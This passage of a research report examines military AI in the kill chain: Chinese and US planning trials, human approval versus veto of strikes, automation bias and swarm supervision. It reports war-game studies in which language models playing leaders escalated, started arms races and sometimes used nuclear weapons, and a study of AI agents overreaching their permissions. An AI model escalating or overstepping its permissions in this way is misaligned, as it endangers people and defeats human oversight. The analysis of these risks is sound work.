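The PLA has long complained of "five incapables" among its officers, who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces and deal with surprises. An officer who approves or vetoes a machine's strikes must at least be able to judge the situation, make a decision and deal with surprises. Software that presents options clearly can help a weak officer choose among them, but that officer may not notice when the right option is missing.

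Some authors warn of "information cocoons", in which officers see only what the system selects and overlook other explanations. Some fear that AI will make errors no human would, and that people may miss these errors because they are hard to imagine. Others expect an enemy to feed the system false signals, maps and videos, to exploit hidden flaws in its software, or to attack the computing centres and power stations it needs.

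This caution has continued into late 2026. An essay in PLA Daily on 5 November argued that AI had embedded uncertainty less visibly in every link of the command chain rather than removing it. This is a serious problem for human approval, because an officer who sees a blurred photograph knows there is room for doubt, but may not realise this if shown only a label reading "launcher, 96 per cent" based on the same photograph.

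### The risks they seldom discuss

Wang and colleagues found much less about dangers beyond the battlefield, including escalation, political instability, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and AI that acts outside human control. They could not tell why, but PLA researchers may be uninterested, discuss these dangers only in classified journals, or leave them to civilian specialists.

The choice of sources probably explains part of the silence, since an engineer who submits a tracking algorithm to *Acta Automatica Sinica* has no reason to discuss nuclear war. The silence is also not complete, because the 2020 PLA Daily essay, which falls outside RAND's period, discusses the temptation to strike first. The essay also warns that several AI systems operating in the same area could interpret that area differently and cause accidents.

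Even within the period RAND covered, three researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology wrote in 2024 that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country", presumably the United States, to intervene abroad. The same argument applies to China, which could also send machines where it would hesitate to send soldiers.

The neglect of escalation matters because the engineering work could make escalation more likely. Suppose intent-prediction software mistakes an American reconnaissance drone near Taiwan for an attack drone. The dispatch system assigns a missile within seconds, and an officer has ten more seconds to approve or veto the shot. A paper on intent prediction would count the error as one misclassified target, but if the missile were fired, officials in Washington would have to decide whether China had just started a war.

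## Timed trials and war games: how much faster, and at what cost

The tenfold savings in the launcher example were invented, but several militaries have looked for real figures by comparing people with software on the same kind of work. Most of these trials cover planning, the work between identifying a target and approving the strike.

### Forty-eight seconds against 48 hours

In May 2025, researchers at Xi'an Technological University wrote that a system built on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios, each with different terrain, forces and other variables, in 48 seconds. They said a conventional team of planners would have needed 48 hours. Reuters, whose investigation appeared in The Jerusalem Post (2025), could not verify this.

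On the reported figures, the system was 3,600 times faster, but the human baseline is odd. A team that got through 10,000 scenarios in 48 hours without sleeping would spend 17 seconds on each, too little to assess anything. GMT8 Press' *Military simulation major breakthrough!* (2025), which drew on the university's website, describes a different task. It says Professor Fu Yanfang's team automated the writing of scenarios for military simulations, and that a commander takes 48 hours to arrange one by hand. The machine would then be 36 million times faster per scenario. With a ratio that large, the commander and the machine were probably not producing the same thing, and the machine may have been varying the settings of a template.

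Either way, the researchers were preparing simulations, not planning an operation, so the figure doesn't indicate how fast the PLA could plan a strike on a launcher. Quick scenarios would still be useful to a force with little combat experience and too little data.

Other Chinese projects let AI play the war game itself. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting*, a program from the Chinese Academy of Sciences called Prophet 1.0 beat human teams seven to one in September 2017 and top teams three to one that December. The PLA's War Skull system, whose second generation dates from 2020, uses modular strategies to adapt to different opponents. Defense One reports doubts about its value in real combat, because such systems can behave unpredictably in complex scenarios.

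Engineers at the PLA National Defense University's Joint Operations College gave an AI supreme command in large computer war games involving every branch of the PLA. The South China Morning Post reports that Jia Chenxing's team modelled this "virtual commander" on human ones, including their personalities and flaws, and that it is confined to a laboratory. Its advantage is that it can command the same simulated campaign thousands of times without a general present. It is not designed to plan better than a human commander, since it copies human flaws.

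### The U.S. Air Force's planning sprints

The U.S. Air Force has published fuller results from its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) trials. In the second trial, in summer 2025, six companies and one military team had two weeks to build software that picks the best available weapon for an identified target. Chinese engineers also study this task, known as the weapon-target assignment problem. Human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software was 400 times faster per plan.

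According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software was about as accurate as people. But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters that some of the software's plans would not have worked and that the errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. Both accounts can be true if the human staff also made mistakes.

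Someone has to find the software's subtle errors, which takes up some of the time it saves. The Department of War reports that in one case 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations were valid, and that one change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. If an officer needs two minutes to check each plan and 70 per cent are sound, the officer will reach a sound plan after about three minutes on average. That is still much quicker than 16 minutes, but far less than 400 times quicker. Checking all ten plans would take 20 minutes, longer than the human staff took to write three.

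The software did better in the third sprint, in September 2025. American, Canadian and British officers and tools from six companies worked out courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the officers took about 19 minutes, and that 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options met the same standard.

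This comparison favours the machines because it sets the best tool against typical human performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers chose problems outside the participants' normal training, put the participants under stress and gave them about 20 pages of new material to remember. The participants also worked with unclassified imitations of their usual data and networks. Meanwhile, the company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operations, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

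Even so, real wars also present staffs with unfamiliar problems and more information than they can remember. If software keeps its advantage under those conditions, it will be most useful when people perform worst, which is also when an officer is least able to spot a bad plan.

In May 2026 the Air Force combined three tools so that software identified possible targets, matched weapons to them and proposed courses of action. One participant, Captain Adam Sochia, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now complete five or six in that time. This is one officer's estimate, and *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that the data were still being analysed. A fivefold gain over a longer stretch of work is still a more believable guide to war than a 400-fold gain on one step, because the slower steps limit the overall gain.

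### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The U.S. Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises provide better evidence about staff numbers than about speed. The XVIII Airborne Corps has used them since 2020 to develop the Maven Smart System, which American forces used in the 2026 war with Iran. Each series begins with basic simulations and ends with units firing live rounds at practice targets, so it covers more of the kill chain than the Air Force's trials.

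*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) is the main source for the comparison between about 20 people using Maven and more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. The larger group supported the cell that handled urgent targets, which many regard as the most efficient in American military history. The Maven team matched its performance, but the two never worked on the same problem, and the staff in Iraq faced real enemies who hid and fought back. The paper draws on interviews and one exercise that Probasco's team attended, and it leaves out operational details.

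Probasco treats the figure of 1,000 decisions an hour as a goal, not a result, and explains that it includes decisions to dismiss targets as well as choose them. If 20 people shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, instead of the 3.6 seconds one person would have alone. A force could therefore give its officers more time for each decision by letting more of them approve strikes, without changing the software.

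The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American lobby group, writes that the time needed to pass targeting data fell from 12 hours in 2020 to under a minute. That figure does not include the time taken to make decisions.

*Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* (2025), published by the U.S. Marine Corps University, warns against relying too heavily on such numbers. It cites the American defence secretary Robert McNamara, who used body counts to measure progress in Vietnam. If superiors count a staff's decisions per hour, the staff has a similar incentive to decide quickly, regardless of the quality of its decisions.

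### Who checked the plans?

The trials differ most in how anyone judged the results and in whether there was an enemy who could respond.

| Trial | Was quality measured? | Who measured it? | Did the opponent adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an scenario system | No result reported | The developers | There was no opponent |
| Prophet 1.0 | Only by games won | The contests' organizers | Yes, human teams could |
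| Second Air Force sprint | Yes: about equal to people | The U.S. Air Force | None described |
| Third Air Force sprint | Yes: 97% valid for the best tool, 48% for people | The U.S. Air Force | None described |
| Scarlet Dragon | Yes: performance comparable to the 2003 cell | The U.S. Army | Units fired at practice targets |

The Xi'an researchers were measuring their own product. The Air Force is not neutral either, because it is promoting the programme, but it also has to choose between competing companies, so it has a reason to find out whose software makes mistakes.

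Trials like these can show whether software works under stated conditions, how long it takes, how often it breaks known rules and whether officers can use it. They can also expose faults. Soldiers at Scarlet Dragon noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and the developers improved it. The Air Force has since made the problems it sets for crews harder. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that during a 2026 sprint, the rules of engagement changed while crews were working, and crews were given problems with no perfect answer.

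An enemy who has studied the software is much harder to imitate. Chang Chih-wei, writing in a Taiwanese naval journal, worries that War Skull and Prophet could help the PLA work out where Taiwan has hidden its forces, and recommends corrupting the PLA's data and using decoys. Against such an opponent, a plan the Las Vegas judges would have called valid might aim missiles at a decoy.

Only combat could show how well the software works after weeks of jamming and lost sensors, or whether commanders still trust it after it has killed some of their own soldiers. Combat is also the only full test of whether faster strikes help win a war. An enemy that loses launchers quickly might give up, or it might scatter the rest and fight for another year.

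### When both sides are fast

All these trials measured the gain to one side. If both sides in a crisis use such software, the people in charge may lose the ability to slow events down.

Suppose that Chinese and American forces face each other near Taiwan, and each can find and destroy a missile launcher in about eight minutes. Washington orders a ship to turn back to signal that it wants to talk. The message takes time to reach Beijing, and officials there need time to decide whether to believe it. Targeting software may register only that the ship has changed course. Meanwhile, both sides know that their launchers may be destroyed if they wait to fire, so each has a reason to shoot first, as a PLA Daily contributor warned in 2020.

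Errors can also build on one another. If a Chinese battery shoots down a misidentified American drone, American software may classify the shot as the start of an attack and recommend striking the battery. To the Chinese, that strike would seem to confirm the original misidentification. People may be less likely to telephone the other side if the steps are eight minutes apart instead of an hour.

RAND explored this danger in a war game in which both sides made wide use of AI and autonomous forces. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) reports that the speed of these forces led to escalation the players had not intended. Some players also changed their forces' level of autonomy to signal resolve. This is dangerous because a force set to act automatically may fire before its owner learns how the other side has responded. Wong and colleagues expect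 machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

This was a single war game, so it is evidence that fast machines can cause unwanted escalation, but not of how often they would. Different players might have kept tighter control of their forces.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can run many more games if language models replace human players. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models as the leaders of eight fictional countries in three scenarios, running each combination of model and scenario ten times. All five models escalated, often in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

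That experiment had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave a fictional US-China crisis to 214 national security experts and to language models simulating teams of experts. The models' responses matched the experts' on much of the general approach, but they could be more aggressive and depended heavily on details of the scenario.

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 nuclear crisis games against one another. In 95 per cent of the games at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in to its opponent. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

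The deadline was a final turn, not a limit on real time, so the result is only indirect evidence about the effects of shortening decision time. It does suggest that a planning tool could give more aggressive advice when its user describes a decision as urgent. The percentages may not apply to the stronger models released since.

A language model that helps a staff plan is a more likely problem than a machine with nuclear launch authority. People sometimes take these games as a warning about the second, but neither Washington nor Beijing says it wants such a machine. The Xi'an system already uses a language model to generate scenarios. If a similar tool consistently ranked the most aggressive option first, officers could become more likely to escalate even while keeping full authority to approve strikes.

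### The argument that AI makes war less likely

Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, two Chinese scholars of international relations, reach almost the opposite conclusion in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Technology on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance* (2020). They accept that AI speeds up the OODA loop, and even call human decision-making the loop's weak point. But they see AI as an "enabler" that improves existing forces, not as the start of a new kind of war. They would call the result "informatization plus specialized intelligence", a more modest description than the PLA's own language about intelligentized warfare.

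Their case for stability begins with assets that a modern force cannot do without, such as command centres, air bases, radar stations and aircraft carriers. China and the United States can each destroy the other's. Cheap drones guided by AI would make such attacks more effective but could not replace these assets, because drones lack the range of a carrier's air group and the power of a large radar on land. Both countries would therefore have more to lose from a war and be more reluctant to start one.

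Jia and Wang think that nuclear deterrence would hardly change. AI can only process what sensors detect, and drones carrying ordinary explosives cannot break open a hardened silo. Drones also could not easily find every mobile launcher hidden in mountain tunnels deep inside a large country, or every submarine in the ocean, and they could not intercept a ballistic missile in the later stages of its flight. A country that suffered a first strike could still retaliate, so it would not need to launch on warning or give its leaders less time to decide.

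The nuclear half of this argument is stronger because it rests on physical obstacles that better software does not remove. But a government may still act on its fears. Jia and Wang acknowledge the risk of accidental escalation where conventional and nuclear forces are mixed. They cite a warning by two other Chinese scholars, Zhao Tong and Li Bin, about American underwater drones. Washington might send these drones to threaten only China's attack submarines, but Beijing could conclude that they were hunting the submarines that carry its nuclear missiles.

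The conventional half has a more serious weakness. Nuclear deterrence is relatively stable because enough weapons survive a first strike to punish the attacker. Jia and Wang's conventional forces depend on bases and command centres that do not survive. If the side that shoots first can destroy most of these before the other replies, their vulnerability encourages an early attack rather than restraint. The side under attack could still reply by firing before the enemy's missiles landed, but it would have only minutes to decide and might be responding to a false alarm.

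Jia and Wang partly recognize the problem. They describe conventional deterrence as less stable than nuclear deterrence and suggest that swarms might one day survive a first strike and retaliate. Until swarms can do that, their argument holds only if both sides expect to suffer terrible losses no matter who shoots first.

### Would leaders have more time to think?

Faster analysis could also calm a crisis by leaving leaders more time to decide. Suppose they have 30 minutes to respond to a warning, and their staff normally spend 20 of them working out what is happening. If software cuts that to two minutes, the leaders have 28 minutes to decide instead of ten. They could use the extra time to check another sensor or call the other government. Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian officer who took part in the third Air Force sprint, hoped that AI would free people to concentrate on "the human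 aspects of warfare".

This works only if the 30 minutes stay fixed. The enemy largely determines how much time the leaders have. If it also speeds up, they may have ten minutes in all and eight left after the analysis, which is less than they had before either side used AI.

The leaders, or the officers below them, must also choose to use the saved time to think. In the trials, officers mostly counted how much more they could do. Captain Sochia described his gain as five more tasks in the same hour, rather than as time to examine one task properly. After the second sprint, Colonel Ohlund welcomed the chance to "execute multiple kill chains simultaneously". A commander who wanted more careful decisions would probably have to order staff to use the time that way, for example by setting a minimum review period for any strike that was not urgent.

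## Human-factors studies: how well people approve and supervise machines

A minimum review period helps only if officers spend it looking for mistakes. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have run many experiments on whether people do this. In most of them, researchers give people a machine's advice and count how often they follow it when it is wrong. Few experiments compare approval with a veto on the same task, and those that do are small.

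### Approval and veto on the same task

In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues had 41 people, more than half of whom had no experience with drones, use four simulated drones to search for soldiers. Each person flew five-minute missions under several arrangements. In the approval arrangement, a drone photographed a soldier and proposed a label (friendly, enemy or neutral), which counted only once the participant confirmed it. In the veto arrangement, the label counted at once, though the participant could change it later. The software's labels were right about 92 per cent of the time.

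Participants identified 89.1 per cent of targets correctly under approval and 88.5 per cent under the veto, a difference that could easily be chance. But under the veto they corrected fewer of the drones' wrong labels and found fewer of the soldiers the drones had missed. When they had to choose a road free of enemies for a convoy, one person chose wrongly under approval and two did under the veto, too few to draw any conclusion from. The uncorrected labels are more worrying, since correcting them was the main reason for having a person there, although each mission contained only two wrong labels.

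This "veto" was also more forgiving than a veto over a missile strike, which a supervisor must use before the missile hits. Participants were correcting a map and could change a label after it had taken effect.

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) tested something closer to a real veto window. For one group, software armed and fired the weapons of four simulated drones unless the participant stopped it within 30 seconds. The other participants fired the weapons themselves, with varying amounts of help from the computer. Nine of the 12 participants were U.S. Air Force officers or trainee officers. The group with the veto had the best overall scores and, contrary to the researchers' prediction, the best grasp of the situation.

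According to the study's summary, this group also destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. The detailed results barely support that. Participants struck only eight targets in total that they had been ordered to spare, the difference between the groups was not significant, and people who did everything by hand also did badly. With only three people in each group, one careless participant could have produced the pattern. The experiment also compared a veto with firing by hand, and firing by hand is not quite the same as approving a machine's proposal.

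Mitchell and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Ruff and colleagues in which people supervising several drones did better with approval than with either manual control or a veto. The direct evidence slightly favours approval for catching errors, but it does not show that people with a veto perform much worse overall. However, a veto lets one person handle more vehicles, according to *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*.

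### Why people who approve stop checking

An officer who has seen a hundred correct recommendations from software has good reason to expect the next one to be correct. Checking takes effort and nearly always confirms the recommendation, so the officer checks less. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a review which found that people made more errors from checking too little when an aid was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better software makes fewer mistakes, but people are less likely to catch the ones that remain.

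Experts also follow wrong advice from machines. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

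People may defer even to a machine that has given them no reason to trust it. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people a rapid series of pictures, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. Participants then had to recall which symbol had appeared on one of them. A robot gave an opinion, which was random, and they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

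When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time and their decision about killing 61.9 per cent of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, only slightly better than chance. Those who changed their answer had been less sure of it than those who kept theirs. The task was meant to make people doubt their memory, so the reversal rates are probably higher than they would be for an officer with a clear photograph to examine.

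Recommendations can also change how much evidence a person wants before saying yes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people who received AI recommendations became more willing to say yes, but their overall performance stayed the same. A commander who looked only at overall accuracy would not see the difference between two targeting staffs if they made the same number of mistakes, one by striking fuel trucks and the other by letting launchers escape.

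### Experiments on military identification

The largest test of automation bias in a military setting is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including 1,000 from Chinese cities. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly. An AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which was sometimes wrong, and most participants could change their answer.

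People who knew least about AI changed their answer after its advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. Skill at the task also mattered. Participants who had got every practice question wrong changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect practice scores. Because some of the advice was right, these figures don't show how often people were misled.

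In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for practice scores and other differences. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

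This is encouraging, but the civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The test also measured only one form of automation bias, following wrong advice. It could not detect the other form, in which a person fails to act because the software gives no warning. Supervisors are especially exposed to that second form.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds, which they treat as a sign of unwarranted distrust. The figure seems too high, because it counts anyone who did not change an answer and so apparently includes people whose first answer was already right.

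Some people distrust machines, especially on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, no participant reported blindly following the robot, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." An officer who shares that distrust could still accept the software's identification of a vehicle as a launcher. People may also be unable to report accurately how much they defer to a machine, since anyone who noticed its influence would probably resist it.

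People make similar errors when they use language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a language model was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* says people might plausibly defer more to fluent, confident prose than to a bare label, but the studies it reviewed did not test this.

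In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), time pressure from a countdown made participants rely more on the AI, and the errors that followed were worse, though automation bias did not become more frequent. The AI also seemed to offset some of the harm that the countdown did to unaided work. A rushed officer may therefore still do better with good software than without it, except when the software is wrong.

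### Why supervisors lose track

People who carry out a task learn what is happening as they go. A pilot who turns an aircraft knows that it turned without checking a screen. A supervisor has to look for the same information, and for most of a shift finds nothing that needs action. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, a review of research on automation, describes how operators lose awareness of what the system is doing and rely too heavily on systems that seldom fail. Yet they need that awareness for the jobs left to them, which are "to monitor" and "to take over".

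Mitchell and colleagues measured how long the drones sat idle or did the wrong thing while waiting for the participant. Participants' failure to notice that a drone needed help caused 63 per cent of this delay in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one. Giving the commands took much less time, so a faster console would have removed only a small part of the delay.

The participants with the veto avoided much of this delay, but they answered questions in a chat window about as slowly as the people who did everything by hand, which suggests that they had little attention to spare. Mitchell and colleagues think they were working hard to keep up with software that acted without them. The sessions lasted half an hour, and a soldier at an air-defence console at four in the morning, after a week without an alarm, has a much harder job.

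Suppose that soldier has ten seconds to veto a strike on a missile launcher. The soldier must find the vehicle on the map, see why the software classified it as a launcher, check for friendly troops and then decide. If the first three steps take eight seconds, two are left for the decision. An equally inattentive approver would need the same eight seconds, but the strike would not happen until they approved it.

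Supervisors must also decide when to step in. Early on, they have little evidence that the machine is making a mistake, and by the time the evidence is good, it may be too late to act. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this dilemma with air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers, using a proposed system in which aircraft would choose more of their own routes and controllers would handle the exceptions. An air traffic controller can ask a pilot to explain, but the supervisor of a missile battery usually has only the software's account of why it is about to fire.

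### What inattention costs

Suppose targeting software makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 of them are wrong. If officers review every recommendation and catch half the errors, 10 wrong strikes go ahead. If they review only one in five, they will see about four of the errors and catch two, so 18 wrong strikes go ahead.

That second figure assumes that the 800 unreviewed strikes also go ahead, which depends on the default. The table compares the possibilities, assuming for simplicity that officers never reject a correct recommendation.

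| What the officers do | Wrong strikes | Real targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Review all 1,000, under approval or supervision | 10 | 0 |
| Approval: review 200 and leave the rest unanswered | 2 | 784 |
| Approval: review 200 and approve the rest unread | 18 | 0 |
| Supervision: review 200 and let the rest proceed | 18 | 0 |

When officers fall behind, a default of "hold" protects people whom the software has wrongly identified, but it also means 784 missed targets. A commander will notice the missed targets long before anyone discovers 16 additional wrong strikes, and will press the officers to clear the backlog. The quickest way to do that is to approve recommendations without reading them. The results are then the same as under supervision, although the force can still say that a person approved every strike.

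Officers may catch fewer than half the errors. Even if they reviewed every recommendation, they would miss 16 of the 20 errors if they did only as well as the inexperienced radiologists did with wrong suggestions, and 11 if they matched the very experienced ones. The radiologists also met a wrong suggestion in almost a third of the later cases, which gave them more reason to stay alert than officers would have if they met one in fifty.

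Full review is expensive but not impossible. At a minute each, 1,000 recommendations take one officer nearly 17 hours, or 20 officers 50 minutes.

### Which remedies work?

Training has the most evidence behind it. The West Point cadets did better than civilians, and experienced radiologists did better than beginners. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with 20 trainee doctors, in which those with more advanced training had about 90 per cent lower odds of automation bias, although the sample is too small for a precise estimate. These comparisons do not prove that training made the difference, because people were not randomly assigned to different levels of training. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short introduction to AI could leave officers more trusting of it than no introduction would.

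*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, recommends practising with deliberately wrong advice so that people learn to recognise mistakes. It also recommends that doctors make their own assessment before seeing the AI's. This second step is sensible but offers less protection than it seems to, because participants in both the aircraft and the robot experiments gave their own answer first, and many still abandoned it. A first answer is more useful if the system records it, because any disagreement between officer and software could then be referred to someone else.

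Many writers on command favor forced delay. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, call passive monitoring insufficient and propose "enforced review cycles" and compulsory checkpoints, but do not test them. Delay should at least limit the more serious errors that came with the countdown in the pathology experiment, but it will do little if the officer has nothing new to examine. Holbrook and colleagues let participants look at the picture for as long as they liked before their first answer, and most still changed that answer when the robot disagreed.

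*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations from the software do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. The sepsis review describes a randomized study in which explanations did not undo all the harm that a biased model did to doctors' diagnoses. An explanation such as "long chassis, raised tube" gives an officer a reason to agree with the software's label, but the officer needs the original photograph to check it. People defer more when checking is harder, so showing the photograph beside the label may help more than a paragraph of reasons.

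Showing officers the software's uncertainty could direct their attention to the doubtful cases. The cadets responded to information about how well an adviser had been tested, and Rebensky and colleagues suggest adding confidence ratings to veto systems, though they did not try it. Suppose the 200 recommendations with the lowest confidence contained 12 of the 20 errors. Officers who reviewed only those recommendations and caught half of the errors in them would let 14 wrong strikes through instead of 18, including all eight errors with higher confidence ratings.

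An independent second reviewer could do more. If this person caught half of the errors the first reviewer missed, the number of wrong strikes in the example would fall from ten to five. None of the experiments described here tested this, and the calculation assumes that the second reviewer is independent. Two officers who look at the same screen, with the same label on the same blurred vehicle, will tend to miss the same errors. To avoid this, the second would need to work from the raw images without knowing what the first decided. Adding a second reviewer would also double the number of officers needed, which a force trying to save minutes may not accept.

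Asking people to decide earlier, as the PLA theorists Sheng, Liang and Song propose, has its own problems. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who wrote rules in advance for an AI agent blocked about 25 percentage points less of its overreach than people who approved its actions one by one. The participants were setting permissions for software, and a military headquarters could give far more thought to rules for weapons. The result is still evidence against assuming that people foresee problems as well as they recognize them.

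### Would PLA officers behave the same way?

None of these experiments tested PLA officers. The closest group is the 1,000 urban Chinese adults in Horowitz and Kahn's survey, but they were members of the public, and the main results pool them with people from eight other countries. Automation bias probably affects PLA officers too, since it appears among doctors, cadets and civilians, but the size of the effect doesn't carry over because it varied enormously with the task and with people's experience.

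Automation bias may be more common in the PLA. People who were unsure of themselves deferred to the software more often, and the PLA complains that many of its officers cannot judge a situation or deal with surprises. Few have combat experience against which to check the software's advice. Kahn and colleagues add that procedures can cause harm if they require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who follows such a procedure can approve a wrong strike without showing automation bias.

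On the other hand, PLA writers have warned their colleagues about these dangers, and regular training that includes faulty recommendations could make Chinese officers as careful as the cadets. Officers might also pay closer attention in combat, where mistakes can kill people, than volunteers do when identifying drawings of aircraft.

Fear of blame could make PLA officers more likely to block a strike or more likely to allow it, depending on what happens if they do nothing. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite finds that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action. If strikes require approval, an officer with doubts can prevent one by doing nothing. Under supervision, the strike goes ahead unless the officer overrules a machine that headquarters has endorsed. If the officer stops the strike and the vehicle turns out to have been a real launcher, the officer will have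 to explain why it escaped.

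## Swarms: how many machines one person can supervise

An officer who approves strikes for one missile battery can usually consider them one at a time. In a swarm, many uncrewed vehicles share information and divide tasks among themselves, so the officer may face dozens of decisions at once. PLA researchers are working hard on swarms, and cooperation among many machines is one of the four kill-chain themes that Wang and colleagues found in PLA-linked journals.

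### How a swarm divides the work

When 20 drones hunt for missile launchers, each drone regularly broadcasts its position, battery charge, payload and detections. When one detects a possible launcher, the software creates new tasks, such as a second look from another angle and perhaps an attack. It gives each task to the drone that can do it most efficiently, usually the nearest one with the right camera or warhead. Another drone takes over the first drone's search area.

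A central computer can make these assignments and take the whole situation into account, but the swarm then depends on it. The drones can instead settle the assignments among themselves by comparing offers, much as PLA Daily's contributors want units to "claim" targets. *Software-defined resilient networking architecture for UAV swarms* (Gan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining central and distributed control of a swarm's communications network, with "control authority" moving to other drones when some are lost. The term refers to authority over the network, not authority to fire.

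The drones' assignments change all the time. If each drone received a new task every two minutes, a person approving every task would have to handle ten requests a minute for 20 drones and 100 a minute for 200. Designers therefore leave most of these choices to software. Most are harmless, since it hardly matters which drone searches which field. But the software can assign an attack in the same way as a search, so to keep human approval for attacks, designers have to treat them differently from every other task.

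### The standard estimate: neglect time and interaction time

The usual estimate of how many vehicles one person can handle comes from robotics. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number "fan-out" and derive it from two times:

- Neglect time is how long a vehicle keeps working acceptably after the operator turns to something else.
- Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring the vehicle back to an acceptable standard. It includes working out what is wrong as well as giving the command.

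The formula is:

vehicles per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

With a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 10 seconds, one operator can supervise 60/10 + 1 = 7 drones. The operator spends ten seconds on the first drone, which then flies unattended for a minute while the operator deals with the other six.

The formula assumes that the vehicles are identical and independent, that both times are constant and that the operator deals with one vehicle at a time. It also assumes that the vehicles need help in turn, and that the operator notices immediately and never rests. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Each drone in the example takes up ten seconds in every 70, so five keep the operator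 busy 71 per cent of the time.

Cummings and Mitchell also add waiting time, which builds up when the operator is busy with another vehicle or has not noticed the problem:

vehicles per operator = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits 20 seconds for attention, capacity falls from seven to 60/30 + 1 = 3. Cummings and Mitchell applied this version of the formula to the data from Mitchell and colleagues' small experiment with a 30-second veto. Waiting reduced predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how much the computer helped, and by 36 per cent even for the group with the veto. Cummings and Mitchell present even the corrected figure as an upper limit.

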